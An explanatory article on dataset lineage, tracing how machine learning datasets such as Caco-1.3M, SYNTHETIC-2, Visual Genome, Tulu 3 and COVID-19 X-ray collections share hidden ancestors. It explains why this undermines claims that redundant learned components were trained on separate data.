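# Hidden ancestry among machine learning datasets, and claims that two systems were trained on separate data

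## Dataset lineage and the claim that two systems learned from separate data

A machine learning system acquires most of its behaviour from the examples in its training dataset. People seldom make these datasets from scratch. They copy, filter, rewrite and merge datasets that others have published, often without recording the links between old and new. Dataset lineage is the full record of the earlier datasets, sources and models that went into a dataset, directly or indirectly. Developers need it to avoid buying or training on the same material twice, and to keep test questions out of training material. Safety engineers need it when they install two learned components to do one job and argue that the two are unlikely to fail together because they learned from separate data.

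Two datasets made for training language models to reason share an ancestor, Omni-MATH, that neither lists as a source. Caco-1.3M, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, holds about 1.3 million problems with worked answers. *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning* (Lin, Pei and colleagues, 2025) names three sources for the dataset's mathematics: the MATH dataset, DeepScaleR and Big-Math. The company Prime Intellect generated SYNTHETIC-2, which mixes mathematics with coding, puzzles and other reasoning tasks, on computers contributed from around the world. Its announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (Prime Intellect, 2025), names only one public dataset as a source, "Skywork Math". But DeepScaleR, Big-Math and the Skywork collection all took in problems from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems that Gao, Song and colleagues (2024)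 published in *Omni-MATH* as a test for language models.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these paths from documentation. Other documents confirm several of the links. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) lists both Omni-MATH and DeepScaleR among its sources, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) lists Omni-MATH among the sources of DeepScaleR, which its experiments used. Li and colleagues then searched for 4,406 Omni-MATH problems and found exact copies of 1,672 in Caco-1.3M and 1,014 in the part of SYNTHETIC-2 with verified answers. They did not report how many problems appeared in both, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 1,014.

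The figure for Caco-1.3M is a little puzzling. Lin and colleagues describe a process in which a language model writes each final problem afresh from a computer program, so few problems should keep their original wording. Perhaps the published file also includes some of the starting problems unchanged. Either way, the leak could have happened without anyone concealing anything. Honglin Lin, Qizhi Pei and Lijun Wu co-wrote both the Caco paper and the lineage study, so some of the people who traced the leaked test problems had helped to make a dataset that contains them.

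### Datasets, ancestors and roots

*Relationships are Complicated!* (Lin, Alrashed and Noy, 2024), a Google study of 2.7 million datasets on the web, defines a dataset by its data points, its origin (the process that first collected the data), its schema (how the fields are arranged) and the website that hosts it. In machine learning, a data point, or record, is typically an image with its label or a question with its answer.

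A derived dataset is made by copying, filtering, relabelling, rewriting or merging earlier ones. The Google researchers distinguish plain subsets from derivations, because selecting records is different from processing them. The distinction matters little for ancestry, since both subsets and processed copies carry over records from their parent.

An ancestor of a dataset is any dataset or source from which it was made, directly or through intermediate datasets. A root dataset is one for which no earlier dataset is known. Omni-MATH is a root dataset, but its problems came from existing sources. Gao and colleagues took 3,242 of them from mathematics contest websites, 298 from the wiki of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a site for competition mathematics, and 888 from the AoPS forum.

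A root has no known parent, but it may still have one that was undocumented or that researchers chose not to trace. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), a project that catalogues datasets by culture, language and region, codes a dataset as original if its coders find no parent beyond generic sources such as surveys or web pages. The coders do not mark derivation that is plausible but undocumented. Li and colleagues, who call roots "leaves", also stop tracing when they reach a dataset released before 2020.

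*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats provenance as a wider record than lineage, covering ownership, custody and legal rights as well as the history of sources and transformations. Two datasets can have different owners and licences and still contain the same photographs, so different ownership is not evidence of separate lineage.

### The lineage graph

A lineage graph is a diagram that shows datasets as points, with an arrow from each dataset to any dataset built from it. A dataset's ancestors are all the datasets reached by following the arrows backwards from it.

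If one team builds dataset B from dataset A, and another team builds dataset C from B, then C may contain records from A, even though the makers of C named only B and may never have heard of A. For example, NuminaMath is a widely used collection of roughly 860,000 problems. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), its makers merged Chinese school exercises, olympiad problems, the AoPS forum, the MATH dataset, a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, and the machine-written problems of Orca-Math. A team that names only NuminaMath in its documentation has therefore drawn on at least six sources.

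The "may" is needed because an arrow stands for possible inheritance. *OpenDataArena* (2025) formally defines an arrow to mean that one dataset is "(partially) derived" from another, without specifying how much was inherited. The makers of a dataset can filter out everything that came from a given ancestor, and the arrow will remain.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a training set built from DeepScaleR and NuminaMath, which makes Omni-MATH an indirect source. Its developers removed questions that shared a run of nine words with common mathematics benchmarks, along with proofs, multiple-choice questions and several other types, leaving about 49,000 problems. If Omni-MATH was among the benchmarks they screened against, few or none of its problems should remain, but the lineage graph would still show it as an ancestor.

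Many problems can drop out along a path. Li and colleagues found 4,265 of the 4,406 Omni-MATH problems (97%) in the Skywork collection, but only 23% in the verified part of SYNTHETIC-2, one step further on. The mathematics dataset LIMO has a documented path from Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR, but it does not appear in their list of datasets with matched problems.

Filtering can also miss an ancestor entirely, because people usually filter for the tests they plan to run. The Skywork developers screened their mathematics problems against the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. They had no reason to screen against Omni-MATH, which they were using as training data.

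### Redundant channels and what they are for

When engineers cannot make a component reliable enough, they often install two or more that do the same job, so that one can cover for another's failure. Each of these redundant components is called a channel. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a self-driving golf cart that measures the distance to obstacles with both a stereo camera and LIDAR, which uses laser light. The designers trusted the LIDAR more and used the camera to check it. They propose two separately implemented neural networks for recognising objects.

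How much a second channel helps depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. Suppose each of two pedestrian detectors misses one person in a thousand. If they miss different people, each will catch nearly everyone the other misses, but if they miss the same people, the second detector adds only cost and weight. Testing each detector on its own cannot distinguish these cases, because the individual scores are the same in both. Bloomfield and colleagues call the correlation between failures the key factor in how beneficial a two-channel design is.

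It also matters whether the channels make the same mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues cite 1990s work on character recognition that drew attention to this. Comparing two channels reveals an error if their wrong answers differ, but if both give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from one shared cause. In the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar. For learned components, training data is an obvious possible shared cause. If neither of two training sets contains people in wheelchairs, or if both contain the same mislabelled images, the detectors trained on them may well fail in the same situations.

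That is why Bloomfield and colleagues list different training sets among the feasible ways to make learned channels diverse, along with different model designs and software tools. The same reasoning leads to separation claims, which state that two channels were trained on data with no shared source. People use these claims to argue that the channels are unlikely to fail together. That conclusion can be false even when the data is separate, since separate teams often make similar mistakes on inputs that are hard for everyone. Two channels may also share some data and still rarely fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues advise that "independence of failures should not be assumed" and ask for experimental data where it exists.

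A claim that two systems learned from separate data has to cover everything each system learned from, including the training data of the model it started from. Few developers train a large model from scratch. Skywork, for example, started from models that DeepSeek had trained and published. If two teams start from the same published model, their systems could share most of their training history even if each team collects its own data independently.

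### Four things two training sets can share

Two datasets share data most directly when the same record, such as an image or a question, appears in both. DeepScaleR and Big-Math have different makers, but Li and colleagues found 3,502 Omni-MATH problems in DeepScaleR and 2,554 in Big-Math. Since there were only 4,406 problems to find, at least 1,650 must be in both.

Two datasets can also share a source, such as a web crawl, a photo-sharing site or a hospital, without sharing any records. Chest X-rays of different patients from one hospital still come from the same machines and the same local population. Lin and colleagues at Google call such datasets "variants", and give the example of two weather datasets that cover different regions and years but were collected in the same way. A shared source can also produce shared records, even when neither dataset was derived from the other. The makers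 of *BRIGHT* (2024), a test of document retrieval, gathered problems from the AoPS wiki and then had to match them against the MATH dataset, because the same contest problems could be in both. Omni-MATH took more than a quarter of its problems from AoPS, and *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes OpenMathReasoning, a large training set, as built mainly from problems on that site. A lineage graph that leaves out websites would not show that Omni-MATH and OpenMathReasoning have this source in common.

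Two datasets can also share labels, or the rules for assigning them. The Skywork developers used a program called Math-Verify to extract the answer from each problem's written solution, and kept the problem only if that answer matched the one on file. They warn that the program can make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Another team could apply the same program to entirely different problems and end up missing the same kinds of problem.

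Finally, two datasets can share a teacher model, whose outputs serve as training data for other models. Prime Intellect used DeepSeek-R1 to write the worked solutions in SYNTHETIC-1, the forerunner of SYNTHETIC-2. Any other dataset with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 shares that teacher, wherever its questions came from, and may contain the same reasoning errors. A model can also influence a dataset that contains none of its output. The *AceReason-Nemotron* developers had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each question up to eight times and kept the questions where its majority answer was correct. This is closer to a shared labelling rule than to a shared teacher, but it still removes questions that DeepSeek-R1 tends to get wrong, so later models don't train on them.

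A claim that two channels "used separate data" can be true in one of these senses and false in another, so it is ambiguous unless the engineer says which is meant. Suppose an engineer trained one channel on Caco-1.3M and the other on SYNTHETIC-2. The claim would be false for underlying sources, because both datasets draw on Omni-MATH. It would be true for the teacher models that wrote the solutions: Lin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and Prime Intellect used DeepSeek-R1-0528 for the solutions meant for direct imitation. The claim is less clear-cut for labels, because a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, checked the consistency of the Caco solutions, and its success rate is also one of the difficulty ratings in the reinforcement learning part of SYNTHETIC-2. Whether the two datasets share records is unknown until someone compares the files.

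### Kinds of evidence

One confirmed common ancestor refutes a claim that two datasets share no source. A search that finds none does not prove the claim, and how strongly it supports the claim depends on which links the search could have detected. Makers' own accounts, audits of documentation and licences, and lineage graphs can trace material even after rewriting has left no matching text, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a link that a dataset's creators failed to report or chose to conceal. Comparing the contents of two datasets requires access to both but no documentation, and it can miss rewritten material. Examining the trained models may help where the data is out of reach. Whether shared data makes systems fail on the same inputs is a separate question that requires experiments on trained models.

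## How new datasets are made from old ones

The most direct evidence of a dataset's lineage is its makers' own account, usually given in a paper or a dataset card (the description posted with a dataset on a hosting site such as Hugging Face). These accounts show that makers create new datasets from old ones using a handful of operations, which they combine in different ways.

The simplest way to make a new dataset is to copy an earlier one, whole or in part. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, did both for Tulu 3, a family of open language models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the team used all 9,500 prompts (questions or instructions for a model to answer) that it had collected from No Robots, a dataset written by expert workers, but only 50,000 of the 22 million in OpenMathInstruct-2. Another way is filtering, which keeps only the records that pass a test.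 The team removed 11.3% of the mathematics dataset NuminaMath-TIR because those problems overlapped with the MATH benchmark.

Other operations change the records. Relabelling keeps the items and replaces their annotations, for example by drawing more accurate outlines around the objects in a photograph. In text datasets, makers can rewrite the question, as the Tulu 3 team did by adding constraints to old instructions. They can also keep the question and have a teacher model write a new answer. GPT4-Alpaca, which *Nile-Chat* (2025) lists among the training data for an Egyptian Arabic model, consists of GPT-4's responses to the prompts in an older dataset, Alpaca. Or they can show a model seed items and ask for more. The Tulu 3 team wrote 33 instructions by hand and had GPT-4o generate 29,980 new ones from them. Makers then often merge the results with other datasets and release everything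 under one name.

Two published classifications divide these operations differently. Lin and colleagues at Google compare finished datasets and, besides variants, define four relations between them. Replicas have the same data and origin but sit on different websites. Versions have the same origin and nearly the same data. A subset contains some of its parent's data points, and a derivation is anything made by transforming or combining earlier datasets.

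Li and colleagues, who study text for fine-tuning language models, classify how one dataset was made from another. "Semantic evolution" rewrites a question. "CoT distillation" keeps the question and has a stronger model write a long worked answer. "Synthetic generation" uses old items as seeds for new ones, "structured fusion" combines material from several sources into composite problems, and "direct inclusion" adds earlier data unchanged. The table shows how both schemes correspond to the operations.

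| Operation | Google relation | Relation in Li and colleagues | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole | Replica | Direct inclusion | Everything |
| Take a subset, or filter | Subset | Direct inclusion | Everything about the records kept |
| Relabel | Version or derivation | No exact match | Items and their source |
| Rewrite questions | Derivation | Semantic evolution | The source, and often the structure of the problem |
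| Generate new answers | Derivation | CoT distillation | Questions and their source |
| Generate items from seeds | Derivation | Synthetic generation | The influence of the seeds |
| Merge | Derivation | Direct inclusion or structured fusion | Everything, unless the makers also edit it |

In the Google scheme, "derivation" covers datasets that share very different amounts with their parents. A dataset with new answers keeps every question from its parent, while a set of 29,980 instructions expanded from 33 seeds keeps very little. Under the Google definitions, a derived dataset also has a different "origin" from its parents, so two datasets with different "origins" can still be parent and child.

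Li and colleagues' scheme is more detailed, but it depends on what dataset makers write down. Some makers write on the dataset's card only that it is "based on" another dataset. The tracing program then infers the relation from context or defaults to "direct inclusion". As a result, "direct inclusion", the label for the most complete kind of sharing, also covers cases where nobody has said how much data was shared.

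### Web text

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and publishes each copy as a snapshot. Makers of text corpora turn these snapshots into training data in fairly standard steps. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, is a typical result. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its makers turned 96 snapshots into 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

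*GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps in order. The program trafilatura extracted the main text of each page. A blocklist removed adult websites, a language classifier kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, and a set of rules removed repetitive or low-quality text. The makers then looked for near-duplicates within each snapshot using MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of documents. After that, they applied most of the filtering rules from C4, an older web corpus, and some of their own.

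FineWeb has since become a source for other datasets. Its makers used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and filtered FineWeb with it. A strict threshold left 1.3 trillion tokens, released as FineWeb-Edu, and a looser one left 5.4 trillion. GneissWeb also starts from FineWeb, so all the pages in GneissWeb and FineWeb-Edu come from FineWeb, although neither dataset was made from the other.

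The Turkish corpus in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) is one generation later. The paper applies its own quality filter to the Turkish part of FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual successor, and also processes newer Common Crawl months that FineWeb2 does not cover. Common Crawl is therefore an ancestor of this corpus both directly and through FineWeb2.

Many teams go back to the snapshots instead. *Olmo 3* (2025), another Ai2 language model, started with 104 snapshots up to the end of 2024. Rule-based filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) used snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and removed exact copies early, cutting 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Removing blacklisted spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion, before further cleaning and selection.

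FineWeb and CuraWeb have different names and makers, and neither contains the other. But they certainly share a source, Common Crawl, and no step in turning its snapshots into a corpus changes that. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a third corpus, built from the 99 snapshots that Common Crawl published between 2013 and mid-2024. FineWeb's 96 snapshots must include nearly all of these, and CuraWeb draws on the same years.

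It is harder to tell from the papers how many records the two corpora share. The CuraWeb team accepted pages that scored above 0.5 for English, a lower threshold than FineWeb's, so a page that scored 0.6 could be in CuraWeb but not in FineWeb. The team also extracted text with a different program, Resiliparse. Two programs can extract somewhat different text from the same page, for example when one keeps a menu or caption that the other leaves out.

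*AICC* (2025) tested how text extraction affects the models trained on a corpus. It extracted text from the same crawl snapshots in two ways, once with trafilatura and once with a parser that relies on a language model, then filtered both results identically so that any difference between the trained models would come from extraction alone. The two corpora have a common source, but a search for identical documents could miss much of what they share. Something similar may explain why *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that documents from C4 made up only 0.04% of mC4-en, a corpus built from a superset of C4's crawl data.

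Published sizes can also mislead. FineWeb removes near-duplicates only within each Common Crawl snapshot, so a page captured in ten snapshots can appear ten times. The Nemotron-CC paper estimates that removing all near-duplicates would shrink FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion tokens to about 0.2 trillion, and DCLM, another widely used web corpus, from 3.8 trillion to 1.0 trillion. Any figure for the overlap between such corpora therefore depends on whether it includes repeats.

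The nearest thing web text has to labels is the rule that decides which pages are good enough to keep, and dataset makers openly borrow these rules from each other. The CuraWeb team followed the preprocessing of FineWeb and DCLM. The AICC team used rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, and the makers of the Turkish corpus applied filters in the style of Gopher and C4. A Turkish corpus and an English one may therefore share no pages and still lack the same kinds of page, such as those with a lot of repeated text.

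*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) proposes merging existing web corpora and treating text that appears in several of them as likely to be good. It compares each corpus's filtering process to an "independent annotator". The method may work well for finding good text, but if two teams apply the same borrowed rules to the same web snapshots, they will agree partly because they share those rules, so their agreement does not amount to two separate judgements.

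Extraction and filtering don't use a teacher model to write text, although one can influence which text is kept, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct did for FineWeb-Edu. Rewriting uses a teacher model to produce new text. Of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion are synthetic text that language models produced from web pages. This synthetic text may share no sentences with FineWeb, even where both come from the same page.

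Makers also reuse finished corpora without going back to the web. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a language model whose English web text comes mainly from TxT360, a corpus published in 2024. The Common Crawl part of TxT360 has about 6.4 billion documents from 99 snapshots. The model's training data also includes TxT360-BestOfWeb, which was made by running a quality filter over that Common Crawl part. If a developer trained one channel on the Common Crawl part and another on TxT360-BestOfWeb, both would draw on the same set of web pages despite the different dataset names.

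### Photographs with new labels

Researchers at Microsoft and several universities published COCO in 2014. It contains about 328,000 everyday photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. People outlined objects in 91 categories and wrote captions for the photographs. Collecting good photographs with clear permissions is tedious, so people making later datasets often reused COCO's and added their own labels.

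Visual Genome is the best-known case. Its photographs are the 108,249 that were in both COCO and YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr images (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, *Visual Genome*, 2016). They make up about a third of COCO.

More than 33,000 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made new labels by describing regions of the photographs, drawing boxes around objects and writing questions with answers. The average photograph has 42 descriptions, and the dataset has 1.7 million pairs of questions and answers. Of the four things two datasets can share, this dataset has the photographs and their source in common with COCO, but none of the labels. Neither dataset's descriptions involved a teacher model.

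Other researchers report a smaller overlap. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports about 51,000 photographs in both datasets, and *Exploring External Knowledge for Accurate modeling of Visual and Language Problems* (2023) reports about 50,000. The figures probably differ because the papers define COCO differently. The 2017 figure is for the captioned part, in which 123,287 photographs have public captions (82,783 for training and 40,504 for validation). The rest of Visual Genome's photographs would then come from the other 200,000 or so in COCO.

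Either all of Visual Genome or a little under half of it is in COCO, depending on the release. The smaller figure applies to an engineer who trained one channel on captioned COCO and the other on Visual Genome, but those datasets still have about 51,000 photographs in common. Researchers who use both datasets have known about this overlap for years. In both papers, they kept COCO's test photographs out of the Visual Genome training set.

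Krishna and colleagues note that most new visual question-answering datasets used COCO's photographs. They list VQA, with 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, and COCO-QA, with 117,684 questions about 123,287 photographs. Human workers wrote the questions for VQA, while a program generated those for COCO-QA. COCO-QA has exactly as many photographs as COCO has with public captions, so its ancestry is easy to guess from its size alone.

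Relabelling does not add new photographs. Krishna and colleagues found that skiing was the most common category among their images, with 2,612 photographs, followed by ballplayers and rackets. They attributed the excess of words for skiing and surfing in the descriptions to the choice of photographs. If COCO has few pictures of people in wheelchairs, every dataset made by relabelling COCO will also have few, however careful the new workers are. This is one reason new labels are weaker evidence of separate data than they may seem.

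Makers can also correct a benchmark's labels without changing its items. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) introduces COCO-ReM, a corrected set of outlines for COCO's 2017 release. The original outlines were often coarse and left some objects out. The team assembled 40,689 outlines for the validation photographs. It took 33,498 from COCO and 6,135 from LVIS, an earlier relabelling of COCO's photographs with 1.2 million outlines in 1,203 categories. The other 1,056 were model predictions that the team kept after checking about 2,500 by hand.

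About 82% of the corrected validation outlines thus began as COCO's own, so much of the original labelling survives in the new version. The team also passed every outline through SAM, a Meta model that separates objects from their background. Any other dataset whose makers refined its outlines with SAM may have the same small errors at the edges of objects, even if none of its photographs come from COCO.

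New labels can still change what a model learns. Sama-COCO is another fresh set of outlines for COCO, and *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023) reports that annotation style affects how trained models outline partly hidden objects. A detector trained on COCO and one trained on Sama-COCO would learn from the same photographs but might outline a half-hidden pedestrian differently.

### Inside a merged collection

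A merged collection is a dataset assembled from many others and released under one name. The mixture that Ai2 used for the first stage of fine-tuning Tulu 3 has 939,344 examples from 19 named components, most of which were themselves made from older datasets.

| Component | Examples | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Five "persona" sets | 284,919 | New prompts by GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and precise instructions |
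| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | A series of datasets that goes back to CodeAlpaca |
| WildChat | 100,000 | Real users' conversations with GPT-4 |
| Aya | 100,000 | Multilingual prompts and answers from human annotators |
| WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix | 100,000 | Safety prompts from earlier projects by members of the team |
| FLAN v2 | 89,982 | A compilation of older language tasks |
| NuminaMath-TIR | 64,312 | The NuminaMath collection |
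| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 50,000 | Problems that go back to the MATH dataset |
| Six smaller sets | 42,855 | Various, including No Robots |

A single component of a dataset can have a long history. Li and colleagues trace Evol CodeAlpaca, part of Tulu 3, to CodeAlpaca-20k, which contains about 20,000 programming instructions. Someone at Hugging Face posted a copy under a slightly different name. Another developer used that copy to make evol-codealpaca-v1, which became a source for Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K. Ai2 removed 3.5% of the Magicoder version because it overlapped with the coding benchmark HumanEval, and added the rest to Tulu 3.

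Papers cite different members of this family. *Tulu 3* gives the Magicoder dataset as the original and cites a 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues, while *Nile-Chat* links to evol-codealpaca-v1. Both are reasonable ways to credit the data, but a reader who compared only the names might not realise that they refer to the same family.

Some ancestors enter the training data by more than one route. MATH is an ancestor of Tulu 3 through both NuminaMath and OpenMathInstruct-2. Ai2 removed problems that overlapped with the MATH test, but that step was not meant to remove MATH's training problems or new problems that others had developed from them. FLAN v2 is both a component of the first-stage mixture and a source of UltraFeedback. Ai2 took 41,635 prompts from UltraFeedback for a later training stage. UltraFeedback's other named sources are FalseQA, UltraChat and Evol-Instruct.

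Data that a team has deliberately excluded can return through another dataset. The Tulu 3 team excluded ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, because those users had never agreed to its use for training. The team also removed the ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback and rejected HelpSteer2 because its prompts came from ShareGPT. But for the later training stages, the team made 65,530 prompts by randomly sampling instructions from the previous mixture, Tulu 2, which included ShareGPT, and adding constraints.

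Tulu 2 contained ShareGPT data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that the mixture had 326,154 examples, and *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists 114,000 of them, more than a third, as ShareGPT. The description of the sampling step does not mention removing these examples, so unless the team did so without saying it, some ShareGPT prompts probably reappeared in altered form. This would be an easy mistake to make because the older mixture was the team's own and had a familiar name.

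Merging alone preserves all four kinds of sharing, because it leaves the records unchanged, but it removes the visible link between a record and its maker. The other operations change what survives. Where the Tulu 3 team thought that a component's answers came from too weak a model, as in WildGuardMix, it kept the prompts and had GPT-4o write new answers. This preserved the questions and their source but removed the old answers and the old teacher. For the persona sets, GPT-4o wrote new prompts to suit invented characters, such as a machine learning researcher with a particular interest. The mathematics and coding prompts did not use existing problems as seeds, so they have no known parent among problem sets, but they share a teacher and a published list of about 250,000 personas with other datasets.

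GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote the answers in WildChat, Evol CodeAlpaca and four of the five persona sets in Tulu 3. Together these sets have 457,196 examples, or 49% of the full mixture, and that share doesn't include WildGuardMix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in the fifth persona set, on Python programming. A second team could avoid every question in Tulu 3 and still end up with much the same teacher by asking the strongest model available at the time.

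OpenHermes-2.5 is another popular merged collection, from a different maker. In Li and colleagues' family graph, its ancestors include FLAN, MATH and OpenAssistant's volunteer-written conversations, all of which are also ancestors of Tulu 3.

Developers then combine merged collections into larger ones. *Nile-Chat* uses both the Tulu 2 and Tulu 3 mixtures, which each contain FLAN. It also uses Open-Orca, which consists of FLAN data with added explanations. FLAN is therefore present in at least three forms, and a search for exact copies would probably find the two in the Tulu mixtures more easily than the one in Open-Orca.

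### Why makers' accounts stop early

The people who make a dataset know things about its origins that nobody else can easily recover. Only the Tulu 3 team could say that a set of 29,980 instructions was expanded from 33 handwritten ones, or which release of GPT-4o produced them. When makers name a parent dataset, they have little reason to invent it. One sentence from Krishna and colleagues about how they chose their photographs is enough to show that Visual Genome and COCO share a source.

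What these accounts leave out is much weaker evidence than what they state. Most describe what the makers downloaded and what they did to it, which is all a reader needs to repeat the work. Earlier steps are described in other papers. By the ordinary standards of citation, a team that says it used NuminaMath has given a complete account, even if it doesn't list what went into NuminaMath.

Tracing a dataset further back takes effort, and makers tend to do it only when they have a practical reason. The Tulu 3 team traced the parts of merged datasets by hand to check their licences. The team behind ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte multilingual text corpus, checked its sources for duplicates and found both a raw and a processed version of one of them, OpenITI, as well as overlaps among three large collections of scientific papers (*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, 2023). Both teams did more than most, but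 neither was trying to establish a full lineage.

There is also no standard place to record a dataset's sources. Li and colleagues found this information scattered across papers, dataset cards, code repositories and blog posts. For datasets on the web in general, publishers can use the usual machine-readable tags to mark one dataset as the same as another or as based on it. Lin and colleagues at Google point out that "based on" could mean a subset, a revision or a new version. In the sample of dataset pairs they used to test their methods, no publisher had declared either kind of link.

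Sometimes the older dataset is unavailable. ShareGPT first became known as the training data for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, but Vicuna's developers never released the exact dataset. Most later makers used a reconstruction that someone else had posted, so even a dataset card that correctly names ShareGPT does not establish that the dataset contains the same conversations Vicuna was trained on.

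## Cases in which hidden reuse came to light

Dataset makers seldom trace their sources back very far, so outsiders are often the ones who discover that two datasets share material. In medical imaging, outsiders have found test images in the training data of models that were supposed to be tested on new patients.

### Chest X-rays in the pandemic

In early 2020, researchers rushed to train models that could recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but few X-rays of patients with the disease were public. Cohen and colleagues gathered some from online publications and websites and released them as the COVID-19 Image Data Collection. Many researchers took their comparison X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection that Kermany and colleagues had published in 2018, which shows only children aged one to five.

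Other people then merged these collections with more images and posted the results under new names. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) calls these "Frankenstein datasets". *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) lists the components of several. The table combines that list with what Roberts and colleagues found about the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a popular collection from Qatar University.

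| Dataset | What it includes |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 Radiography Database | COVID-19 Image Data Collection, Kermany X-rays |
| COVIDx | COVID-19 Image Data Collection, COVID-19 Radiography Database, RSNA, Figure 1, Actualmed |
| QaTa | SIRM, Radiopaedia, Chest Imaging |
| COVID-QU | QaTa, SIRM, COVID-19 Image Data Collection, COVID-19 Radiography Database, RSNA, Kermany X-rays and four others |
| RSNA | Part of ChestX-ray14 |

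The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released its X-rays for a competition on detecting pneumonia. SIRM is the Italian radiology society, and COVID-QU includes its images both directly and through QaTa. COVIDx and COVID-QU have three components in common, so an engineer who trained one channel on each would be using those three for both channels.

This kind of merging can lead researchers to unknowingly test a model on its own training images. Gueguim Kana and colleagues trained a model on the COVID-19 Image Data Collection and the Kermany X-rays, then tested it on the COVID-19 Radiography Database to check that it also worked on images from elsewhere. That database had a different name and different makers, but it already included both training datasets. A model can do well on such a test by memorising images, so the result was weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients.

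Roberts and colleagues noticed the overlap during a systematic review of models that use X-rays and CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020, kept 415 after an initial screening, and examined only the best-documented ones in detail. The first version of the review covers 61 papers, and the University of Cambridge, whose researchers led the review, says the final version covers 62. The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

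The 61 papers had problems besides hidden overlap. Many of the datasets were small, and 16 of the papers used the Kermany X-rays for comparison, often without mentioning that the patients were children. A model trained on adults with COVID-19 and children without it can score well just by telling adults from children. Two models could share this flaw even if their COVID-19 images came from different hospitals.

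Models can also learn to recognise the dataset an image came from. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from X-rays and found that a model could still identify the source. It scored between 0.92 and almost 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the other images come from another, a model that recognises the source will appear to recognise the disease.

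### What merging removed

Reposting removed much of the information that could have exposed the copies. Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, which also records details such as the scanner's manufacturer. Most of the public copies were compressed image files without these details.

Some datasets also circulated under more than one name. Many papers refer to the Kermany X-rays as the "Mooney" dataset, after the person who posted a copy on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. The survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images* notes that some studies called the COVID-19 Image Data Collection the "Montreal database collection".

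Even fairly detailed accounts became vague about individual images. In *Exploring the Effect of Image Enhancement Techniques on COVID-19 Detection*, Rahman, Khandakar and colleagues (2020) combined 18,479 X-rays into the COVQU dataset. All 14,863 comparison images came from RSNA. Of the 3,616 COVID-19 images, they report taking 2,473 from the Spanish collection BIMCV, 183 from a German medical school and 400 from another repository, but they give only a combined total of 559 for SIRM, GitHub, Kaggle and Twitter. Readers therefore can't tell which images came from Kaggle, or whether the person who posted them there had taken them from SIRM.

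COVQU also has the problem that images for different diagnoses come from different sources. Rahman and colleagues reported an accuracy of up to 96.29%, but when they mapped which parts of an X-ray had influenced their models, those parts were often outside the lungs. This could mean the models had partly learned to tell RSNA's images from those from other sources.

The COVQU images probably went into later versions of the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which Rahman had posted on Kaggle, because descriptions of those versions give the same counts of 3,616 COVID-19 X-rays and 6,012 X-rays with other lung opacities. If so, RSNA images were added to a database that already contained two well-known collections, and its name stayed the same.

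### The practice since the pandemic

Researchers still combine these datasets. Moustapha, Tasyurek and Ozturk (2025), in *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models*, merged images from the COVID-19 Radiography Database with a smaller Kaggle dataset and reported an accuracy of 99.57%. They then repeated their tests on another public dataset, which they call external. It may well be external, but public COVID-19 datasets share so many sources that a different name is not enough to show it. They also renamed all their image files to make them easier to track, which removes one clue for spotting copies.

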